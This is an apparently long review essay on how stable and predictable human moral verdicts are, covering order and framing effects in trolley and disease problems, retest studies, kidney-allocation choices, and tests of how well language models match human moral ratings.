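Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether these effects come from inexperience by giving pairs of cases in different orders to philosophers and two comparison groups. Order effects were about as large among the philosophers as among the others, even though people who think about moral dilemmas for a living might be expected to have settled views, notice a loaded description, and remember the case they judged a minute ago.

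Of the philosophers who saw a case like Push before one like Switch, 73% gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 54% of those who saw them in the opposite order. The order also seemed to influence their principles. Later in the questionnaire, 46% of the first group endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62% of the second.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effects in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 academics from other fields. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or *Drop*, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the victim in front of a runaway boxcar. Participants then chose between programs in two stories like the disease problem, one worded in terms of people saved and the other in terms of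 deaths.

Half the participants were told to reflect. They had to wait at least 15 seconds before each question, and were asked to use that time to think of arguments for and against the act and of how they might respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the other participants, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

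Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 meaning neither good nor bad. Throwing the switch received an average rating of 3.2 when participants saw Switch first and 4.2 when they saw it after Push, so the average moved from mildly good to slightly bad. Seeing Switch first had only a weak effect on Push, which averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. The share of participants who gave both actions the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push did.

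Philosophers did no better than the other academics on any of these cases. Changing the wording of the disease-type stories had an even larger effect. In the first such story they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when they mentioned people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

Reflection changed some verdicts. People who had to reflect were less likely to give both trolley cases the same rating (39% compared with 54%). But the order of the cases influenced them as much as it influenced the others. A longer delay or a discussion might have reduced this effect, since the required delay was only 15 seconds, though most people took far longer.

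Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found no smaller effects among the 77% of philosophers who said they already knew about trolley problems and double effect, the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion about them before the study, or the 20% who claimed expertise. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of all the other philosophers. The order made a larger difference among the ethicists, but there were only 99 of them in that comparison and the gap between them and their colleagues could be due to chance.

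The philosopher Regina Rini found the 2012 results puzzling. Peter Singer has argued for decades that failing to give to the distant poor is like failing to save a drowning child, so if you ask him whether the two differ, he can remember his answer instead of working it out. Philosophers who have taught the trolley problem many times should likewise report what they always say, whichever case comes first. Rini suggested that many had never settled on a verdict, or knew that their verdicts varied and did not rely on them. The 2015 study included questions about familiarity and stability in response to an early version of this criticism. Rini replied that people may call their opinions stable because admitting otherwise sounds unprofessional. This is plausible, since a questionnaire can't establish whether someone would have given the same answer a year before.

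The results of a later study were slightly more favourable to experts. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) describes how Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann adapted five known biases to moral stories and tested them on laypeople and expert moral philosophers. In one story a shark is swimming towards five swimmers, and the question refers either to people saved or to people killed. Horvath and Wiegmann reported that some of the biases affected even the experts, but that the experts had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases.

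### Could it be reasonable to respond to the order or the words?

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that an earlier case can give people relevant information. Someone who judges Push first may notice that throwing a switch also kills a person who was in no danger, and may reasonably judge Switch more harshly, which Horne and Livengood call updating. They count a difference as a genuine order effect only if it appears in answers given after people have seen all the cases, when everyone has the same information. They add that order also affects perception, and nobody concludes from this that we should stop trusting our eyes. Sometimes order is part of the evidence, as when a smile followed by a frown means something different from the reverse.

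Schwitzgebel answers that experts are unlikely to learn anything from a brief questionnaire about cases they already know. He agrees that the existence of order effects is not by itself a reason to reject a source of evidence, and says the worry depends on how large and common they are. He also points out that the 2012 question about double effect came after all the cases, so it meets Horne and Livengood's standard.

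The 2015 study weakened that last argument. In it, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, so the earlier effect of order on that principle did not reappear. The case philosophers judged did influence another principle. Of those who had judged Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push. But the two groups had seen different cases, so they could have been updating their principles in response. The shifts in verdicts on particular cases are well supported, but the evidence that order alone changes experts' principles is mixed.

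The psychologist David Mandel raises a similar objection to the disease problem. He argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the two descriptions state different facts, and it makes sense to answer them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have the same effect on the second story a participant sees. Instead, answers to the second story moved towards those people gave under the opposite wording. Experts on framing effects should also know that the numbers are meant to be exact, but the effect was no smaller among the philosophers who knew about framing effects.

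A predictor can mostly ignore whether a shift in someone's verdict is reasonable. If Ana has just judged a case about a drowning robot, a prediction of her next verdict has to take that into account, even if she learned something from the case.

### How many people change their verdict?

Most of these studies are between-subjects experiments, in which each person sees one version and researchers compare the groups. If 94% approve in one group and 78% in the other, the difference is 16 percentage points. Demaree-Cotton interprets such a difference as the chance that a randomly chosen person would have given the opposite verdict under the other version. She collected the published experiments that reported suitable figures and found that, where the effect was significant, about 20% of people would have changed their verdict.

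McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups doesn't show how many individuals would change. Some people might move against the trend and cancel out others who move with it. Suppose a share *a* of people approve under one version and a share *b* under the other. Then

fewest who would change = the difference between *a* and *b*

most who could change = *a* + *b*, or 2 − (*a* + *b*) if *a* + *b* is greater than 1

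The table applies this to four results, assuming that each person has one definite answer to each version.

| Verdict | Share giving it in each version | Fewest who would change | Most who could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley is acceptable (Switch first / Push first) | 94% / 78% | 16% | 28% |
| Karl should throw the switch (Switch first / Push first) | 68% / 32% | 36% | 100% |
| Philosophers choose the gamble (deaths / people saved) | 79% / 32% | 47% | 89% |
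| Pushing the man is acceptable (Switch first / Push first) | 46% / 48% | 2% | 94% |

The highest numbers are unrealistic, because they require a lot of people to respond to the order or wording in the opposite way from everyone else. But the last row shows that individual verdicts can change even when the average stays the same. Psychologists often describe Push as immune to order effects, but the experiments behind that claim show only that any changes in opposite directions roughly cancel out.

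To see whether wording changes an individual's verdict, researchers have to give the same person both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of moral framing effect, because between-subjects designs alone cannot accurately estimate the extent of such effects. They conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. In a within-subject design, however, people may remember their first answer and repeat it to appear consistent. People also sometimes change their answers when the question stays the same, so researchers need to include an unchanged question for comparison before they can attribute a person's reversal to the wording.

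Demaree-Cotton notes another ambiguity in the 20% figure. It could mean that everyone is vulnerable a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are always vulnerable and the rest never are. She expects the truth to be somewhere in between. The difference matters for predicting a single overseer's verdicts. If only a fifth of people are vulnerable, a few test questions could show whether the overseer is one of them, and for most overseers the wording would hardly matter.

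McDonald and colleagues give a better estimate of the average shift caused by describing outcomes positively or negatively. They combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Among the between-subjects experiments, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. The results showed signs of publication bias, including a cluster just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. Correcting for the missing studies reduced the estimate to 0.22.

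As a rough conversion, suppose people's inclinations to approve follow a bell curve and opinion is about evenly split. The uncorrected effect of 0.50 would then move approval by about 20 percentage points, from about 40% to 60%, which is close to Demaree-Cotton's average. The corrected effect of 0.22 would move it by about 9 points. The two papers disagree more about what such a shift implies for the reliability of moral judgment than about its size.

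McDonald and colleagues' estimate depends heavily on one story, because about 85% of the between-subjects results came from the disease problem or a modified version of it. Demaree-Cotton excluded the original disease problem because it asks which program people favour, which may not be a moral verdict. The other stories in the meta-analysis also showed an effect (0.46 before any correction, compared with 0.55 for the original disease problem), so the effect isn't limited to epidemics.

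Changes to the question have a much better-supported effect on moral judgments than changes to the surroundings, such as the bad smells in the disgust experiments. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts research on framing, which still looks solid, with research on priming, which has failed badly to replicate. In priming, a barely noticed cue is supposed to sway people. The post argues that framing effects should no longer count as evidence that almost anything can sway judgments. A designer can reasonably worry more about the wording of a question to an overseer than about the overseer's surroundings.

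Demaree-Cotton also gives reasons to expect smaller framing effects in everyday moral judgment than in these experiments. Outside ethics, framing has less influence when people hold strong attitudes, as many do about abortion, or when a matter involves them personally. The laboratory cases are also strange, and their right answers are hard to see. These are reasons to expect smaller effects for lying and stealing, but larger ones for an unprecedented dilemma, where an overseer is likely to have a weak attitude and see no obvious answer. None of these experiments tested how much novelty matters.

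Real questions also combine several influences. If the wording, the order and the response format each had an independent 20% chance of deciding Ana's verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton raised this possibility but knew of no research on how frames interact. Their effects might add up, cancel out, or fall on the same few people each time.

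## Would the same person give the same verdict again, and does reflection settle it?

Ana may change her verdict on the 1,000 copies even if the AI asks in the same words and the same order both times. If she approved the deletion last week and opposes it today, a predictor trained on last week's answer will get today's wrong.

One possible remedy is to give her more time to think. That would help if thinking led her to a verdict she then kept.

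### The same dilemmas a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which one person would die so that five could live, and repeated them six to eight days later. Participants rated whether the agent should act on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning neither. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so a change of order cannot explain the results. The researchers changed only the characters' names, to make the repetition less noticeable.

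Psychologists usually summarise such data with a test-retest correlation, which measures how closely people's earlier answers match their later answers to the same questions. It is 1 if the two sets of answers line up perfectly, and 0 if the earlier answers don't help to predict the later ones. The correlations for the six dilemmas averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. In 2017, Helzer and colleagues had also found a correlation of 0.66 when people gave yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart. The match is partly a coincidence, because Helzer's group correlated each person's average across the five dilemmas, which cancels out some of the changes in single answers.

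A correlation of 0.66 is just under the 0.70 that many psychologists consider adequate, but that threshold is only a convention, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also counted how many ratings changed. On average, 49% of ratings shifted, typically by about two points, and 14% crossed the midpoint, reversing the verdict on whether the agent should act. The average reversal covered 3.56 points, more than half the scale, so most were not small movements around the middle. The reversals were spread widely, with 54% of participants reversing at least one verdict, mostly on only a few dilemmas.

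People could have had good reasons to change their verdicts, such as an argument they had thought of during the week. To check, the researchers invited everyone back for a third round after another six to eight days, and analysed the answers of 241 people. Nearly half of them had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone between rounds, and 16% said they had changed their mind as a result. That 16% accounted for 17% of the shifts and 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds, so they changed their answers hardly more often than everybody else.

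Self-reports are weak evidence because people may not know why their verdict changed. But people who scored higher on measures of open-minded or reflective thinking did not shift their ratings more often either. Scores on these measures were at most weakly related to reversals, and in conflicting directions. One of the questionnaires was also unreliable in this sample.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude from the third round that the changes did not generally last, though one would expect them to if they came from reasons. People who had reversed their verdict on a dilemma had about five times the odds of reversing it again a week later.

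Reversals on 14% of dilemmas could arise in several ways. Perhaps everyone gives their usual verdict 92.4% of the time, since 2 × 0.924 × 0.076 ≈ 0.14. Or perhaps 72% of verdicts never change, and people decide the other 28% as if by tossing a coin, which would reverse half of them. Or perhaps each reversal is a lasting change of mind. If reversals are equally common in the following week, the first two explanations both predict that half of the people who reversed a verdict would reverse it back, while the third predicts that they would keep their new verdict.

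| | Chance of reversing after an earlier reversal | Chance of reversing after none |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts waver equally | 50% | 8% |
| 28% are coin tosses and the rest are fixed | 50% | 8% |
| Every change lasts | 0% | 16% |
| Rough estimate from the study's odds | 36% | 10% |

The estimate is closer to what wavering would produce than to what lasting changes would, but it cannot show whether all verdicts waver a little or some waver a lot. It implies that about two-thirds of the people who reversed a verdict kept the new one for another week. If every reversal came from wavering, half would have kept it, so some of the changes may have been lasting. The estimate leaves out the study's statistical adjustments for differences between people and between dilemmas.

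Some of the variation may be measurement error. A participant might misread a dilemma, or take a real decision more seriously than a questionnaire. Whether the participant's opinion changed or the questionnaire measured it badly, an AI that learns from questionnaires has the same problem, because the recorded answer may not match the person's later verdict.

### Choosing between the same kidney patients

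In a sacrificial dilemma, a person chooses between acting and doing nothing, but AI researchers who collect moral preferences more often ask people to choose between two options, as in the kidney studies. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave people such choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had sixty pairs of hypothetical patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in varying positions on the screen to make the repeats harder to recognise.

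Study Two, the larger of their two experiments, had 52 participants in the analysis. Five features described each patient. In one of the repeated pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependants, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

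The researchers measured response stability, the share of times a person gave their own most frequent answer when asked about the same pair repeatedly. It averaged between 99.0% and 99.6% for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

A stability of 86% is less impressive than it looks, because the more frequent answer always makes up at least half of the total. Each repeated pair came up twice a session, and a person who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). So the 14% of answers that differed from a person's usual choice can't be compared with the 14%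 of verdicts that reversed between two rounds in the sacrificial dilemmas.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. Participants saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual one. Inattentive participants would more likely have answered quickly.

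Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two sessions with the same person matched on about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for two different people. A person's judgments in one session therefore appear to be only slightly closer to their own judgments in another session than to a stranger's.

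This comparison exaggerates how much people disagree with themselves. Each single-session model learned from about sixty answers, while the models of different people learned from all their sessions and so had less random error. When the researchers generated answers from a simple, fixed rule, models trained on separate sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs. The 80% figure is below that, which is evidence that people do change how they choose, but by less than the comparison with strangers suggests.

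### Instability and prediction errors

Keswani and colleagues ran a larger version with eight features. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, and tested how instability affected AI models. As in the smaller study, people changed their answers more often on comparisons that were difficult by their own standards. People who relied on more features were also less stable.

The researchers split participants at the median on response stability and on how well models of the same person from successive sessions agreed. This left 147 people who were stable on both measures, 153 who were unstable on both, and about a hundred in between. The researchers then trained AI models and tested them on choices the models had not seen.

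Neural networks trained separately on each person's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on all participants' answers together. But GPT-2 made more errors in every group than the personal models did. Its gap was smaller mostly because it was less accurate than the personal models for stable people.

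Changing answers may not explain the whole gap. Stable participants also tended to use fewer features, and a person who mainly looks at how many years a transplant would add is easy to predict even from a small sample of choices. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare stable and unstable people who use equally complicated methods.

For the least stable group, prediction errors also became more common as the number of comparisons since the model was trained grew. The trend was statistically significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested and just short of significance for the fourth. If these people's answers had contained the same amount of random noise every day, the error rate should have stayed level. The increase suggests that the weight they put on different features was also drifting. Newer data would help with drift but wouldn't make random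 answers easier to predict.

Even the stable participants changed somewhat, relying increasingly on whichever features they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues point out that the participants could have been discovering what they cared about, or could have tired of reading eight features and started to skip some. An overseer would want the AI to follow her later answers if she had discovered her priorities and her earlier ones if she had grown tired, but her choices alone are not enough to tell which happened.

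### Is novelty or difficulty responsible?

All the repeated kidney pairs were new to participants at first, yet people gave the same answer about 99% of the time on the easy ones. People can therefore give stable verdicts on cases that are new to them.

The number of features to consider does not explain the difference either. In one of the easy pairs, the patients differed on all five, just as in the three controversial pairs. The difference seems to depend on how close the call is. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person put on each feature and used these weights to score both patients. For the controversial pairs, the gap in scores correlated with response stability at 0.43, so people were steadier when one patient scored clearly higher.

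This measure of difficulty is partly circular. If someone answers erratically, a statistical model will find that no feature influences them much, which makes every pair look like a close call. Boerstler and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling each person's weights to the same overall size, and the correlation remained. But the studies did not randomly make any pair harder for some participants than for others, so they cannot establish that difficulty caused the instability.

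Evidence from other kinds of question is harder to fit with this explanation. Rehren (2020) found that verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as responses to the general statements on two questionnaires about moral values, even though philosophers designed the dilemmas to be hard. A dilemma that divides a population may still be easy for most of the individuals in it. A person who never accepts killing has no difficulty with Push, and neither does a person who always counts lives.

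The comparison also gives no sign that people answer familiar questions more consistently. Most adults have presumably thought about loyalty or fairness before answering a questionnaire about them, and fewer have considered whether to kill one person to save five. If novelty had a large effect, Rehren should have found a difference, unless something else made the questionnaire answers less stable and offset the effect.

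So the evidence favours difficulty as the explanation, but it cannot rule out an effect of novelty, because a case can be new to a person only once. A retest compares the first verdict with one given after the case has become familiar, or compares two later verdicts, so it does not measure how much the first verdict could have varied.

Suppose Ana has no inclination either way about the copies. When the AI first asks, she happens to think of hostages and opposes the deletion. On another evening she might have thought of old files and approved it. She remembers her answer and repeats it whenever the AI asks again. Her response stability would be 100%, although no predictor could have done better than chance before her first answer. After that, a predictor could be right every time by repeating her answer.

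Ana might instead give inconsistent answers for the first few weeks, then more consistent ones as the idea of copied minds becomes familiar. A retest soon after the first question would then underestimate how predictable she will eventually be. A study that reports only one average for all sessions would show neither pattern.

A close call, in which the considerations nearly balance, is different from a case in which a person doesn't know how much weight to give one of them. Ana may not know whether losing a copy counts for anything. The case will be easy for her if she decides that it counts as a death, because a thousand deaths are a lot to accept for one week, and just as easy in the other direction if she decides that it counts for nothing. Her verdict could then be extreme, confident and highly stable, even though it followed from a guess about the copies that she might as easily have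 made the other way.

Experimenters could test for an effect of novelty by inventing many equally hard and equally strange cases and explaining the underlying idea to half the participants some weeks beforehand. If novelty makes verdicts harder to predict, a predictor should do worse on the first answers of participants who heard no explanation. Each person would answer each case only once, so memory of an earlier answer would not affect the results.

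### Does thinking it over settle the verdict?

If reflection usually moved people towards the same kind of answer, designers could predict that answer and ignore the earlier fluctuations. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene reported something close to this in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012). In their first main experiment, people who had just solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers rated sacrifices as more acceptable, but this difference did not appear in two later repeats. People who solved more of the puzzles before judging the dilemmas also gave more cost-benefit verdicts, with a correlation of 0.39.

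That correlation has not held up well. Pereira reports values of 0.14 and 0.08 in the two repeats, neither reliably different from zero. Paxton's own group reproduced both results in 2014 with another dilemma, but the statistics correspond to a comparison of only 17 people. FORRT's database entry *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* lists two replications of the 2012 paper and classes both as failures. These may overlap with the ones Pereira describes, so the two counts should not be added together.

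In another of their 2012 experiments, Paxton and colleagues tested whether people respond to the quality of an argument when they have time to consider it. Participants read about consensual incest between adult siblings, and then a strong or weak argument that it was morally acceptable. Some answered immediately, and others had two minutes to think first. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when people had the extra time, as one would expect if reflection helped people tell good reasons from bad ones.

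A 2022 paper, also called *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, reports two preregistered replications with Czech students, both with considerably larger samples than the original study. They did not find this pattern. Among 347 students, neither the quality of the argument nor the time to think affected how acceptable they found the act. Among 717 students, the strong argument had a very small advantage, but it was no larger for those who had time to think. The researchers conclude that the effect either does not exist or depends on the circumstances or the kind of participant.

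Most people condemn incest firmly, so an argument against incest taboos is a hard test of persuasion. But people also tend to keep their verdicts in other dilemmas. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked participants to choose between two options and then to consider reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Participants usually kept their original choice.

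This seems to conflict with the retest studies, where many people changed their verdicts without hearing any argument. Timing may explain the difference. Someone who has just made a choice can remember it and may want to defend it, but a week later they may have to judge the case afresh. An overseer who resists every counterargument on Monday could therefore still give the opposite verdict the following Monday, so her resistance would be poor evidence of a settled opinion.

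Longer instruction sometimes has more effect. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, found that teaching people philosophy could change their moral views by making them rely less on intuition. Deliberating more went with greater confidence in a view rather than a change in it. Greater confidence might make a verdict steadier, but people can become more confident of whichever answer they happened to start with.

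The effect of reflection also depends on what people think about. When Ng, Luke and Gawronski asked participants to find reasons for their choices, the participants became more sensitive to moral norms, which is not the direction Paxton and colleagues would have expected. An instruction to reflect is therefore part of how a verdict is elicited, and Ana might reach a different verdict if asked to justify herself to others than if asked to consider the consequences.

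### Changing the principle to fit the verdict

A person who notices a conflict between a verdict and a principle has to revise at least one of them. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied this with the case of a surgeon who could kill one person for their organs. Nearly everyone rejects the killing, but most people also agree that in matters of life and death you should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives".

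In one experiment, 195 people judged a series of stories that ended with either the surgeon story or one unrelated to morality. They then rated their agreement with several statements, including the principle about saving lives, on a slider with no numbers or marks. People who had just judged the surgeon story agreed with the principle 0.79 standard deviations less than the others did. About six hours later, 67 participants returned and rated it again. The difference was then 0.59 standard deviations, and the researchers found no reliable sign that it had faded.

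Nobody had told the participants that their beliefs conflicted, and the missing marks made it harder to repeat their earlier rating from memory. This makes it less likely that they were just trying to look consistent. But six hours is a short time, and only about a third of participants came back.

The experiment shows how a single case can change someone's general views without changing their verdict on that case. If Ana's first reaction is that the copies must be spared, she might then agree less that saving human lives comes first, and an AI that had recorded this as one of her principles would have to update its record. Her verdict on a later case about animal experiments could change too.

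The surgeon case was chosen because people feel strongly about it, but they may not react strongly to the copies. When a verdict is weak, a person might keep the principle and change the verdict instead. Ana might decide that she had been sentimental about the copies and approve deleting them to save lives. Revising either the principle or the verdict would remove the conflict, so the designer could not predict which she would revise just from knowing that she dislikes contradictions.

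### Becoming consistent without reaching the same answer

People often become more consistent when they have another chance to answer. A 2026 conference paper, *Fallible but improvable*, reports an experiment in which 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The two cases in each pair were morally equivalent, so a consistent person should have rated them the same. In the first round, participants rated the two cases differently in 62% of the pairs.

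They then judged the cases again in one of three ways. One group saw each case on a separate screen. A second group saw both cases of a pair together. A third group also saw both together, but only after looking at their original answers and judging whether these were consistent.

| How people judged the cases again | Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent | Average reduction in inconsistency score |
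|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 38% | 23% |
| Both together | 52% | 38% |
| Both together, after a question about consistency | 51% | 48% |

The inconsistency score adds up the differences between a person's ratings across the five pairs. Seeing the cases together reduced the score by a statistically significant amount more than seeing them separately. Asking about consistency reduced it further, but not by a statistically significant amount. Some people who admitted that they had been inconsistent kept their answers, and others became more consistent without admitting any inconsistency.

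Across all three groups, people reduced the inconsistency in 63% of the pairs they had originally rated differently, left it unchanged in 30% and made it worse in 7%. Chance alone would produce some improvement in these pairs, because they were selected for being inconsistent and the random errors that pushed their ratings apart need not recur. This effect cannot easily explain the drop in the overall inconsistency score, which also includes the pairs people had rated consistently at the start. Even among people who judged the cases one at a time, the average score fell from 5.11 to 3.68 out of a possible 25.

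The results are encouraging for a designer who can ask people twice, because they suggest that each person's second answers will be more consistent with each other than the first. But they do not include which ratings people settled on. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a 2 to one case and a 5 to its equivalent. If they notice the difference, and Ana changes her 5 to a 2 while Ben changes his 2 to a 5, both become consistent, but their average ratings, which were identical, are now three points apart.

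The same thing could happen to Ana alone. If the deleted copies remind her of hostages one day, she might make all her verdicts about digital minds fit that comparison. If they remind her of old files on another day, she might make her verdicts fit that one instead. Each set of verdicts would be consistent, but the two sets would contradict each other. A model trained on either set would predict her answers well if she were tested the same day.

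In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, judging Push first made people more consistent across the two trolley cases and harsher on Switch, even when they had been told to reflect.

To test for convergence, researchers could randomly assign some people to see the comparison with hostages first and others to see the comparison with old files first. Everyone would then see both comparisons, hear the main arguments and reconsider their answers over several weeks. If the two groups ended with similar verdicts, reflection would have reduced the influence of the first comparison. If each group became consistent but the groups still differed, the outcome would still depend on which comparison came first. Even if the groups' average verdicts were similar, researchers couldn't tell whether a particular person would have reached the same verdict from the other starting point, because each person can encounter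 the case for the first time only once.

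## How well do AI systems predict human moral verdicts on unfamiliar cases?

A designer who wants to know what Ana would say about the 1,000 copies could ask a language model instead of relying on psychology. Language models, the AI systems behind current chat assistants, learn to continue text, and their training text contains a vast number of moral judgments. Some of what they learn might carry over to a case nobody has written about.

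How well a model's accuracy carries over to unfamiliar cases depends partly on what the designer asks it. "Is it wrong to delete the copies?" asks for the model's own verdict, while "What would most people say?" asks for a forecast of people in general. "Here are forty of Ana's earlier verdicts. What would she say?" asks for a forecast of one person, which is what an AI with an overseer needs. Most studies ask for the model's own verdict and then check how closely it matches people's average answer.

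A model's own moral verdict can differ from its forecast of what people will do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models short cases in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. It asked whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and whether the model would report it. The models nearly always called reporting right, but they predicted much less often that people would do it, and less often still as the relationship got closer. When a burglar was the witness's best friend, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him was right but that people wouldn't do it. The models' own decisions were closer to what they called right than to what they expected of people. However, the study did not ask the models to predict what people would judge to be right, only what people would do.

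### Matching the average

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known favourable result, from 2023. Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

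Other researchers used crowdsourced moral judgments to train Delphi, a model built specifically for the task and published in 2025. According to Schröder and colleagues, it did substantially better than general-purpose models such as GPT-4 but picked up biases and cultural limits from its training data.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models came closer to the average human rating of everyday behaviour than nearly all individual people did. Individuals are at a disadvantage in this comparison because their own answers contain quirks that averaging cancels out.

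As in the fishing experiments, a model that predicts the average verdict well may still predict Ana's poorly. In a later experiment by Schröder and colleagues, people rated the execution of surrendering enemy troops at −2.49 on average, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The standard deviation was 2.37, so someone who guessed the average for each person would typically miss by about two points.

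High correlations are also easy to get when the cases are clear-cut. Schröder and colleagues reused 30 of the 464 scenarios, all with average human ratings above 2.3 or below −1.9. A predictor that could only answer "good" or "bad" would reach a correlation of 0.99 with those averages. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on these 30 cases without capturing how people weigh competing considerations.

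### Changing a few letters

Schröder and colleagues suspected that the models were responding to familiar strings of words. They changed the meaning of each of the 30 scenarios while keeping most of the words, sometimes by altering a single letter. They recruited 400 Americans, 374 of whom passed an attention check, and randomly assigned each to rate either the original or the reworded versions. Four models rated both versions ten times each, after seeing some example scenarios with ratings.

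| Original (and reworded) act | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him (to shave him) | −2.94 (0.48) | −3.90 (−3.82) |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully (rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.60 (−1.35) | 3.86 (3.81) |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats (rats) in the neighborhood | −2.78 (1.24) | −3.96 (−1.59) |

Changing the cats to rats changed GPT-4o-mini's rating, but the rating stayed negative. The model's average did not change sign for any of the 30 pairs, while people's average changed sign for eight pairs and moved to exactly zero for a ninth.

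The next table compares the four models. Centaur is a version of Llama that other researchers trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments to simulate people.

| Model | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
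| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's own ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, about five times as much as GPT-4o-mini's.

A correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 is less useful than it might look, because people's ratings of the original scenarios correlated at 0.54 with other people's ratings of the reworded ones. Copying the original ratings would have done as well as GPT-4o-mini and only slightly worse than Llama and Centaur. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated at 0.98 with people's ratings of the originals, so it was still predicting verdicts on the original scenarios.

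Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to similar text and not to similar meaning. The evidence is strongest for the two GPT models. Ratings of the original and reworded cases were less closely related in people than in Llama and Centaur, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A second analysis did find that rewording affected these two models differently from people.

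Some of the reworded scenarios are also bizarre. In one, a man stops his wife from leaving Earth or interacting with aliens, and in another, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. The instructions told both people and models that strange words were not errors, but a model might still have treated "shave" as a typo for "shame". People also disagreed more about most of the reworded scenarios, so the averages the models had to match were less informative.

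A more basic limit is that these tests measure reading comprehension. Hardly anyone needs to form a new moral view to see that shaving a man is different from shaming him. A model that passed would show that it understands the sentence. It needs that kind of understanding to predict a verdict on the copies case, but that case is hard to judge even for people who understand it.

The models are also old. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models make fewer mistakes with negations and opposites, so a current model would probably detect that the convicts are guilty. This is a guess, because nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models released in 2026.

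The nearest recent test reverses the design by pairing different wordings that have the same meaning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave 100 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten. This suggests that rewording a scenario rarely changes the models' verdicts, but a model that ignored changes of meaning would pass this test as easily as one that understood them, so a tester also needs pairs that differ in meaning.

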